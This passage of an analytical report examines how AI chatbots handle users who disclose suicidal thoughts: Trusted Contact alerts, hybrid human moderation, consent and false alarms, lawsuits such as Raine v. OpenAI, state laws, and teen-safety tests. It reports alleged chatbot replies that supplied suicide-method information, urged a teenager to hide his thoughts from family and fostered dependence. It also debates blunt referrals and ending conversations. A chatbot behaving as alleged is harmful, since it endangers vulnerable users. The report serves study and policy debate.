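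A message that vague may get a vague answer, so the assistant asks whether Dan should know about the suicidal thoughts. The user decides to add, "I've been having thoughts of suicide. I'm safe tonight, but I don't want to keep it to myself." Before the user sends it, the assistant asks what they will do if Dan is asleep. They settle on texting 988 if things get worse and contacting a friend in the morning.

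Varadarajan and colleagues recommend testing this kind of help. A chatbot could help the user choose someone they consider safe, draft a short request and ask when that person is free. They warn against assuming that a relationship is safe, promising how the other person will respond, or treating the user's reluctance as a failure. They also cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience. These findings are a reason to let Dan decide for himself whether he has ten minutes, though they don't show that a suicidal person is wrong to worry about being a burden.

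For much of this exchange, the evidence comes only from human helpers. As OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells friends and relatives, research shows that asking people whether they are suicidal does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but a question from software might affect people differently. Choosing a contact and planning what to do if that person doesn't answer are parts of the safety plan, which researchers have tested as a whole and with a clinician. Callers do better when they feel a counsellor has connected with them, but that finding is also about human counsellors.

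The evidence from chatbots is thinner. Varadarajan and colleagues found a link between chatbots suggesting a friend or relative and users contacting someone they trusted. They also found that, among the 98 people who answered a question about delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges, those whose chatbots more often helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to report having delayed. Both results are correlations between things people remembered from the past year.

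Nobody appears to have tested whether help with wording makes a suicidal person more likely to send the message. People do ask chatbots for help with difficult messages. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents used ChatGPT to decide whether to end a friendship that was upsetting them, and then to write the message ending it. That may have been the right decision, but people can also use help with wording to end relationships.

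Some users will have no one like Dan to talk to. About 40% of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants said that having nobody they trusted to talk to was one reason they turned to AI. The assistant could suggest a peer-support group to these users, or follow the safety plan's third step and help them look for company where they don't have to tell anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

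Choosing whom to bring in is easier on an ordinary day than in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults choose someone in advance. The user enters one adult's name, email address and, preferably, phone number in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept, and either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

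If OpenAI's automated monitoring later finds that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who has not received this warning can assume that no conversation has gone to the reviewers and that the contact will not be notified.

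If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It gives the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI does not share the conversation. The message also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, and that the system may have misread the situation. OpenAI advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide and to avoid guilt-inducing remarks such as "Think about how much it would hurt me".

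The feature partly addresses the burden problem, because the user doesn't have to ask for help at the moment when asking feels most selfish. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person before adding them and suggests how to explain why. That conversation may help as much as any later message, because someone will then know that the user sometimes struggles.

But an hour is a long time in an acute crisis, and the contact may be asleep or at work when the message arrives. OpenAI says this is not an emergency service, and its announcement gives no evidence that a notification prevents an attempt.

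Trusted Contact also helps only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other users had not seen any mention of it. When a colleague opened a new account, ChatGPT did not bring it up. When they asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to a user who types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

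A handful of accounts cannot show how many users OpenAI has told about the feature. But if many people first learn of it in a crisis, it loses its main advantage. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

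These people already attended peer-support groups and knew that other people could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Someone who believes that others would be better off without them may name nobody, and Lockman doubted that a chatbot could help them past that belief as a trained clinician might. She still thought the feature gave people another chance to get human support.

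### A human moderator in the chat

Another design has a person in the conversation from the start. Supportiv, a US company, runs anonymous text chats in which up to five people with similar problems talk with each other and a trained moderator. A classifier scans the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts. The moderator then asks the user directly whether they want to kill themselves right now.

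*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) covers 169,181 of these chats from 2024. Moderators identified 14,401 cases of suicidal thoughts, 5,472 of them active. The classifier flagged 87.5% of the cases, usually before the moderator asked about suicide. In active cases, the moderator asked an average of 71 seconds after the flag.

The classifier also raised 14,735 flags that moderators did not confirm, so slightly more than half of its flags were false alarms. Supportiv had chosen to accept many false alarms to miss fewer people. False alarms caused little trouble because the moderator was already in the chat, and a user who wasn't suicidal only had to answer a question.

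The 87.5% may be too favourable. The study counts a case only if the moderator identified it, so a user whom both the classifier and the moderator overlooked would not count as a miss. Moderators also saw the classifier's flags, which could have influenced their judgement. A language model's check of the classifications rarely differed from the moderators' judgements, but it could contain the same errors.

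The results on mood cover only users with passive suicidal thoughts and users with none. Between the start and end of a chat, depression scores fell by about 26% in the first group and 29% in the second. A language model estimated these scores from the users' messages, and the study did not compare them with scores for people who had not joined a chat. All the authors are current or former employees of Supportiv, which sells the service to employers and health plans.

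Supportiv, however, removed users with active suicidal thoughts from the group once a moderator had established the danger, and sent them to a web page with links to crisis lines and emergency services. The study does not report whether they contacted anyone. Supportiv may have had good reasons for this, including the safety of the others in the chat, but its most suicidal users received a cold referral rather than a warm handoff, even though a human moderator was in the conversation.

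### Alerting someone without consent

Supportiv collects no identifying information, so its moderators have nobody to alert. Trusted Contact alerts only a person the user has chosen. AI companies often know enough about their users to contact the police, a crisis service or a relative without asking the user.

In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal, who hid her own suicidal thoughts as a young woman, predicts that far fewer suicidal users would confide in ChatGPT if it began notifying people. Those who can't tell another person would then be alone with their thoughts, which she considers worse than confiding in a machine. Her argument depends on the chatbot never encouraging suicide and giving healthy, supportive replies. A reader objected that this can't safely be assumed. Freedenthal replied that these were minimum conditions,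 and that if chatbots met them, adults should be able to disclose suicidal thoughts without losing their autonomy.

Nobody appears to have measured how many users would stop confiding, but her prediction is plausible. Some of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants had already turned to AI partly because they feared what a professional might do. One of Freedenthal's readers, who became suicidal after her husband's suicide, wrote that ChatGPT had saved her life and that being able to say she was suicidal without someone calling the police had been essential.

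Freedenthal's own evidence can also support alerting. She cites a study in which 48% of US adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or doctor. For people who hide it, a chatbot's records may be the only warning anyone could act on. An alert might have reached Sophie Rottenberg's family weeks before she told them anything, although she might never have told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts if she had expected an alert.

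Supporters of alerting can also point out that suicidal crises are often brief. Whiteside describes a kind of tunnel vision in which people may make permanent decisions they would not otherwise make, and may feel very differently within hours or days. On this view, a refusal made at the worst moment may not reflect what the person wants the rest of the time. But a person who wants someone to step in may not want the police, and Whiteside and her colleagues have urged AI companies to avoid "carceral" responses, meaning those that involve police or confinement.

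It matters who receives the alert. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was in distress about being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among people they described as homophobic. An alert to their family could have outed them. For others, the person closest to them was the cause of the crisis. A company that picks the nearest relative can't reliably know these things, but a user who chooses their own contact probably can.

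### False alarms at scale

Even a very accurate system would send many mistaken alerts. Suppose that a company monitors 100 million adults in a week and that one in a thousand is in serious danger. Its classifier flags 90% of those in danger and 0.5% of everyone else. Human reviewers then send an alert for 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the mistaken ones. All these numbers are invented.

| | In serious danger | Not in serious danger | Total |
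|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Users the classifier flags | 90,000 | 499,500 | 589,500 |
| Users for whom reviewers send an alert | 81,000 | 24,975 | 105,975 |

About 85% of the classifier's flags are mistaken. After human review, 24% of alerts are mistaken, but mistaken alerts still go out about nearly 25,000 people a week, and no alert goes out about 19,000 people who are in danger. If each review took five minutes, the company would need more than 1,200 full-time reviewers.

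The invented classifier is also far more selective than Supportiv's, which flagged about 9.5% of the chats in which moderators found no suicidal thoughts. At that rate, the company would get about 9.5 million mistaken flags a week. Supportiv could tolerate the rate because suicidal thoughts were much more common in its chats and a moderator could ask users about them.

Freedenthal's objection changes the result further. If a quarter of the people in danger stopped confiding because they feared an alert, correct alerts would fall from 81,000 to about 61,000, and 25,000 people in danger would have neither an alert nor the conversation. Whether alerting saved lives overall would depend on how often alerts and conversations each prevent a death, which nobody knows.

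The harm from a mistaken alert also depends on who receives it. An unnecessary text from a chosen friend slightly embarrasses the user, but an unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous. A company could reduce both kinds of mistake by having a trained person talk to the user in the chat before anyone alerts an outsider. Supportiv's moderators show that asking the user can clear up a false alarm within minutes, but doing this for hundreds of thousands of people a week would require a very large staff.

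With any of these arrangements, a stranger may read something the user thought was private. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rate seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot's replies. Honesty about uncertainty came first, openness about the limits of privacy second, and warmth last. A company that may show a conversation to reviewers or alert someone should therefore tell users before they confide, even though some will then say less.

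## How liability and regulation push the response

A company deciding how its chatbot should answer a suicidal user also has to consider how the conversation would look in court. If the user dies, the family's lawyers will read the log. If the chatbot talked with the user for months, they will have thousands of messages to criticise, rather than the one they would have if it had given a crisis number and little else. A jury may give one terrible reply more weight than all the good ones.

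Lawsuits also show courts only some of the results. A person whom a conversation helped get through the night has no reason to sue, and the family of someone who read a crisis number, closed the app and later died may never think to blame the app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users die under a policy of short referrals and two of their families sue. Under a policy of longer conversations, 80 users die, but eight families sue because the logs contain more to object to. The real numbers may look nothing like this, but a company that tries only to avoid lawsuits could choose the policy under which more people die.

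### What a family has to prove

Most of the lawsuits so far are American. To win a negligence claim, a family must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused the death.

American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, but anyone who begins to help must use reasonable care. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a careless helper can be liable if they increase the danger or if someone is harmed by relying on their help. An assistant that promises to stay with a user all night may lead the user to put off calling a friend. If it then handles the crisis badly, the family can argue that the user relied on it. That argument is harder to make if the assistant only gave the user a crisis line number, because the user had less to rely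 on.

Referring a suicidal user to humans and saying no more gives a company only limited legal protection. Giving a crisis line's number is itself a form of help, and a company could do it carelessly, for instance by sending someone to a line that has closed. A referral also does not remove any liability for what the chatbot said earlier. A helper who stops must not leave the person worse off than before, so a companion app that cuts off a user after months of nightly conversation could face a claim for doing so.

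Talking to a suicidal person does not automatically create a legal duty to prevent their death. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help and from seeking it. But they had voluntary, noncommercial counselling in mind, and OpenAI charges many of its users. The families suing OpenAI object to things ChatGPT said as well as to what it failed to do.

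Therapists and hospitals have stronger duties because of their relationship with the patient, and they can sometimes detain someone. Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the study led by Ryan McBain, told Fortune that chatbots lack this responsibility and mostly "put it right back on the person". In a Florida case about a mass shooting by a ChatGPT user, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone and could not have known what the user was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about a user who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that they wanted to die.

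Under strict product liability, a family must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one version of this claim, that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California also has a second test, under which a design is defective if its benefits don't outweigh its risks. Once the family has shown that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove the benefits. A company that let its chatbot try to strengthen users' protective factors would therefore want good evidence that this helps, and no clinical trial yet provides it.

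Causation is often the hardest part of a suicide case. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have custody of the person. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court also allowed for liability where a defendant's negligence leaves someone unable to resist an impulse to end their life. Since even clinicians cannot predict who will attempt suicide, lawyers on both sides will struggle to show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

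### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets the family pursue claims Adam could have brought himself.

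The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about ways to die, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, and presented itself as the one who really knew him. If these allegations are true, these were grave failures under any policy. A chatbot trying to strengthen Adam's protective factors would have withheld that information and encouraged him to confide in his family and rely on the people who knew him.

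But the Raines also object to ChatGPT staying in the conversation at all. They trace this to three versions of OpenAI's instructions:

| Date | What the instructions said, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
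| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm, with self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The family's lawyers may go too far in reading the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, since a teenager who says he wants to die is not necessarily asking for content that promotes self-harm. The May 2024 wording is close to what many clinicians recommend. The lawyers' better argument is that OpenAI told ChatGPT to keep talking even though its safeguards could fail in long conversations. They cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which scored 100% on tests involving self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

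According to the complaint, ChatGPT asked Adam what still mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family, which is a protective factor. A crisis worker might well have asked the same question and used the answer to involve his family. The complaint presents the exchange as part of ChatGPT's change from homework helper to "confidant and therapist", and alleges that ChatGPT never sent him elsewhere.

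The Raines go further in their claim of unfair business practices, arguing that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence by using open-ended questions and clinical empathy to change Adam's feelings. If a court accepted this broadly, a company could face liability in California for much of active engagement, even when the chatbot did it well. The family wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up. They also want the court to make it notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, which would bring in someone the child had not chosen.

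In its answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said Adam had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Claims Journal (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had reached out to people and they had ignored him. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, blocked the claims (*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). Applying that law to text a company's own model has written would extend it considerably.

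The hundred referrals are the closest thing to a test of whether a referral is a defence. They help OpenAI argue that it acted reasonably and that Adam knew where to find help. But they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger many times, which makes it harder to argue that his death was unforeseeable. Fortune (2025) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT often failed to offer crisis resources. It also reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The Raines argue that the referrals themselves created a false impression of safety while the conversation continued. A bare referral with nothing harmful around it would be a much better defence than these referrals.

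No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death. In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate the case with 11 others. Matthew Raine opposed the request and OpenAI supported it, according to Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The judge paused all 12 cases until the court assigned a coordination judge. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the strict liability claims would fail, though the families could still sue for negligence.

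### The other lawsuits

The coordinated cases do not all involve suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. Of the first eight cases, five involved a death and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four relied on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. A new statute on crisis replies could therefore also affect lawsuits not brought under that statute.

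Some plaintiffs complain about what ChatGPT did not do. In June 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had done too little to prevent his suicide (Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). They allege that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced that suit with two others involving users who survived. Its claims include negligence, invasion of privacy and deliberately encouraging suicide. Giving Mathias a crisis number and ending the conversation would not have addressed the alleged failure to alert emergency services.

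US states are bringing a different kind of case against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide.

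A deception claim depends on whether the company's promises were true, so a state generally does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. A company can reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less, whether its chatbot strengthens users' protective factors or only refers them to humans. A referral-only chatbot could also lead to a claim if the company advertised it as safe for children and it failed to recognise a crisis.

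The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, which she filed after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and rejected the companies' free-speech argument at that stage. The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) slightly overstates the decision. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and did not finally decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before it reached a jury.

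That distinction will be hard to apply to a crisis conversation. A missing crisis banner or age check is clearly part of the design. A chatbot's agreement that life is hopeless looks more like an idea, but the company's training may have made such replies likely. The Raines describe both as design choices.

### What the law requires when a user discloses suicidal thoughts

Legislators have mostly avoided defining a good conversation with a suicidal user. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators may let such a chatbot engage with users only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include a notice referring them to a crisis service.

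New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer the user to a crisis service. Its definition of a companion covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Adding these features to help a chatbot support people in crisis would therefore make the law more likely to apply.

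Illinois's 2025 law instead forbids anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. It defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. The law doesn't require a crisis protocol.

Federal medical-device rules depend on what the maker intends its software to do. Software intended to treat or prevent a disease or condition can be a medical device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle generally is not. A company that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for suicidal thoughts would probably face regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that made no such claim about its general assistant might not, even if the assistant had the same conversations with users.

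| Rules | When a user discloses suicidal thoughts | Work on protective factors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Not mentioned, so permitted, though one reporting duty may discourage it |
| New York, AI companion law | Make reasonable efforts to detect the danger, and refer the user to a crisis service | Not mentioned, so permitted |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | No set response | Forbidden if it amounts to therapy without a licensed professional |
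| Federal medical-device rules | No set response | Permitted, but the maker may need FDA authorisation if it presents the software as treatment |

The California and New York laws allow an assistant to refer a user to 988 and then help them text a cousin, or to display the number and end the chat. Neither law requires it to ask whether the user is safe, stay until a counsellor answers, or find out why the user does not want to call.

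SB 243 may still favour the shorter reply. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but they need not report how many users reached anyone. They must also report their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user. This requirement is more sensibly read as concerning harmful responses, since the same law requires a reply that refers the person to help, but a cautious lawyer could see it as a reason to avoid the subject altogether. The law also lets injured users sue, and its duties add to those under other laws, so an operator that follows the protocol can still face a negligence claim.

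In Illinois, what a chatbot may do depends largely on where ordinary support ends and therapy begins. Asking who has been easiest to be around lately sounds like something a friend would do. Writing a six-step safety plan with someone is closer to what a clinician does, although trained non-clinicians also write them. A company unsure how a regulator would classify such a plan has good reason to have its chatbot give a crisis line number without one. Miers and Yeh describe a proposed New York bill that would likewise bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*.

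### The case for a safe harbour

Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Yeh, a law student there, argue that laws and lawsuits are increasingly based on the assumption that chatbot companies must prevent suicide. Since companies can't always prevent it, any conversation before a death becomes a legal risk. Miers and Yeh expect companies to respond by directing users to the 988 crisis line even when nobody has mentioned suicide, or by ending conversations. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicidal users, because each user they detect is another case in which a court could say they should have acted.

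They point to social media, where companies under similar pressure have restricted or banned discussion of suicide. In their view, this moved the conversations to places with less oversight and support. They propose considering liability shields like the one in Section 230.

Kaveladze and colleagues also blame fear of liability for template referrals, but their remedy is narrower. A developer would be protected only if it could show that its product followed agreed crisis-support guidelines, and it would have to cooperate with independent audits. They want developers, clinicians, regulators and people who have sought help online to agree on standards before courts set them case by case.

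Utah already has a limited version of this for mental health chatbots. Under a 2025 law, a supplier can defend itself against claims of unlicensed practice if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must cover, among other things, clinical involvement and how the chatbot responds to a risk of harm. The defence wouldn't protect a company from a wrongful death claim, which is the risk Kaveladze and colleagues have in mind.

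A conditional safe harbour is easier to defend than broad immunity, but its effect would depend on the guidelines. Guidelines based on FirstAidBench could protect the developer of a chatbot that only notices distress and refers the user to a human, while guidelines based on K-Bench would also require the chatbot to ask about the danger. Neither test measures whether users are safer, so a safe harbour adopted today would protect companies for following expert opinion. That may be reasonable, since courts often judge doctors by accepted practice, but the guidelines would need to change as evidence arrived. A developer should lose its protection if it knew of a serious fault and did not fix it.

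### The case for keeping the pressure on

Lawyers and campaigners on the other side think it takes lawsuits to make companies act. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raine case could change the whole industry, because a precedent might apply to every AI product. After the Character.AI ruling, Tech Justice Law hoped it would force Silicon Valley to "pump the brakes".

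Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a company would not volunteer, because families can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. An auditor who relies on the company's cooperation may see less. If a company could not be liable for a reply that encouraged suicide, it would pay for preventing such replies, while families would bear much of the harm when prevention failed. Regulators could replace some of the pressure from lawsuits, but only if they had enough staff and power.

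The best evidence for this view is the timing. OpenAI published a post about the limits of its safeguards in long conversations on the day the Raines sued. Claims Journal reports that after the suit, the company announced changes including parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI has since said that it is still strengthening ChatGPT's safeguards. In the same update, it said it expects more lawsuits, though it presented the two subjects separately.

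The lawsuit probably affected at least when the changes came, because a company rarely announces so much so soon after a lawsuit by coincidence. But the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the changes. OpenAI was also facing news coverage and pressure from regulators, and it may already have been working on some of the changes.

### Whether either effect has occurred

The evidence that liability leads to blunt referrals is weaker than supporters of this claim suggest. Kaveladze and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots have refused risky questions or answered them with hotline numbers, but they cite no company documents or interviews that show why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists both legal protection and users' safety as goals, so it cannot show which led to a particular reply.

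In Nepal and colleagues' audit, newer chatbots repeated the referral less than their predecessors did, and the drop was largest for OpenAI, the main target of the lawsuits. OpenAI's models also kept asking whether the user was safe. If lawsuits were pushing companies towards blunt referrals, replies should have become blunter as the suits multiplied. Gemini 3.7 Flash fits that prediction better because it rarely asked about safety and kept repeating the referral, though Google attributes its approach to search.

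Transluce found that newer models had improved, but this doesn't show what effect lawsuits have had either. The improvement could come from fear of being sued, better training methods or advice from clinicians. Models from companies that few families have sued improved too, perhaps because those companies were watching the cases against OpenAI.

Liability may have more influence on what companies decide not to build. In early 2026, none of the six companies that Saltz and Leibowicz compared described having its chatbot write a safety plan with a suicidal user. Lawyers may have advised against it, or the companies may have lacked evidence that it would work. If a chatbot never offers a plan, there is no log of one for a court or a researcher to examine.

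Researchers could test whether a new state law changes chatbots' replies by sending the same simulated disclosures through the companies' apps from several states, before and after the law takes effect. If replies became shorter in the state with the new law but not in similar states, the law would be the most likely cause. The researchers would also need to record whether the chatbot asked about safety and helped the user contact someone, because counting crisis numbers would not show whether a referral ended the conversation or started one.

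## What an AI system may properly take on

Even a company that could never be sued would have to decide what its chatbot should do when a user is suicidal. Some of the reasons for holding back, and for staying in the conversation, have nothing to do with the law.

### Reasons to hold back

Medicine requires anyone who treats a patient to have good grounds for thinking the treatment does more good than harm. No trial has shown that talking to a generative chatbot makes suicidal people safer, so by this standard a chatbot should not treat them. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review, found that crisis handling was the most common concern, raised in 20 articles. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* adds that chatbots can do harm by supplying dangerous information and by failing to direct people to help.

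But nobody has shown that a chatbot's referral makes people safer either, and the chatbot has to reply somehow. Much of active engagement isn't treatment. A friend might ask whether someone is safe and whom they could text, and wouldn't need a trial to justify it. A company, however, gives the same procedure to millions of strangers, and common sense is a poor guide to what will help them. The online skills training that seemed safe was followed by more self-harm. The standard of evidence should therefore rise as the chatbot's work gets closer to treatment, from little new evidence for asking directly about suicide to a trial for spending weeks on someone's sense of purpose.

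Another objection is that nobody takes responsibility for a chatbot's reply. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians, unlike AI, accept a duty of care and enforceable rules about when and how to act. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* answers that the companies are morally responsible for harm, because they keep some control over their chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. That seems right, but a good therapist may worry about a client overnight and ring the next day, while the responsible executive has never heard of the user. *Why care resists coding* argues that simulated empathy lacks this kind of responsiveness to a vulnerable person. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to be the only one who knows about the danger. It is a weaker reason for the chatbot to give only a short referral, since nobody rings the user the next day after a referral either.

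Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, argues that small failures put large numbers of young people at risk when millions use the same system. If 1.2 million people a week disclosed suicidal plans and a chatbot mishandled one disclosure in a thousand, it would fail 1,200 people a week. Human counsellors make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones, and a colleague may notice. Scale also multiplies good replies and corrections, and a referral that puts people off will do so everywhere. Whichever policy a company prefers, it should release any change to a small share of users first.

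The deepest objection is that an AI cannot offer the human tie that protects people. Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, argues that good clinical encounters depend on recognition, an idea from Hegel in which each person freely treats the other as someone whose reasons count. In her example, a patient wants to postpone a heart test because her son needs her, and the doctor takes that reason seriously even while advising against the delay. A chatbot can produce the same words, but Kreitmair argues that it has no choice about producing them, is not conscious and cannot be wronged. She thinks acceptance is meaningful only from someone who could have disapproved. If so, a chatbot is easy to confide in because it won't judge, but for the same reason it cannot meaningfully accept anyone. Harcourt, in *What should we do about chatbots?*, similarly urges people to see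 chatbots as tools and not as new members of the human community.

Kreitmair considers the objection that many patients have no clinician available, and answers that staff shortages do not oblige health systems to provide inadequate encounters. This is a fair answer to a hospital that wants to replace its nurses, but it doesn't help a person awake at three in the morning with nobody to ring. Her argument still leaves room for useful work, since she accepts chatbots as sources of information alongside clinicians, provided they don't imitate a person. A chatbot doesn't need to recognise the user to find an open crisis line or help word a message to a cousin, who can recognise them.

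### The case for handing teenagers over quickly

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in autumn 2025. They used teen accounts except on Claude, which only allows adults. Testers posed as teenagers with signs of 13 conditions, including depression, eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal ideation. Some sent a single explicit message, and others let the signs emerge over a long conversation.

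All four chatbots generally responded well to explicit statements about suicide. They took these seriously, gave crisis contacts and encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult. In longer conversations they missed warning signs and went off topic. Meta AI suggested a possible eating disorder but switched to discussing stomach problems when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was best at connecting scattered signs and continuing to raise them, though Common Sense Media still judged it unsafe for this purpose.

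Common Sense Media concludes in its assessment that teenagers should not use these chatbots for emotional support. It recommends that a chatbot that detects a mental health concern give crisis resources, urge the teenager to contact a trusted adult immediately, and then end the conversation or redirect it firmly to people. The chatbot should not ask follow-up questions that invite more chat. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who feel the chatbot is helping will wait longer to tell an adult. It also worries that teenagers may trust the chatbot about their mental health because it is good at homework.

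These fears are reasonable, but the tests could not show that a rapid handoff works better, because Common Sense Media did not measure teenagers' mental health, the effectiveness of crisis lines, or whether teenagers follow the advice to seek help. It presents its findings mainly through transcripts, which show how conversations fail but not how often.

It is also inconsistent about what a good handoff involves. It criticises chatbots for offering to stay with a teenager who is working out whom to contact, though a good gatekeeper would do the same. Elsewhere it lists help with choosing a contact among the chatbots' improvements, and says that providing a referral is not the same as helping someone access care. By that standard, a chatbot that gives a number and ends the chat has not done enough.

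In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, using scenarios and safety criteria they had developed with 12 clinicians. In about half the conversations, the chatbot received an extra prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

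| Failures on | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
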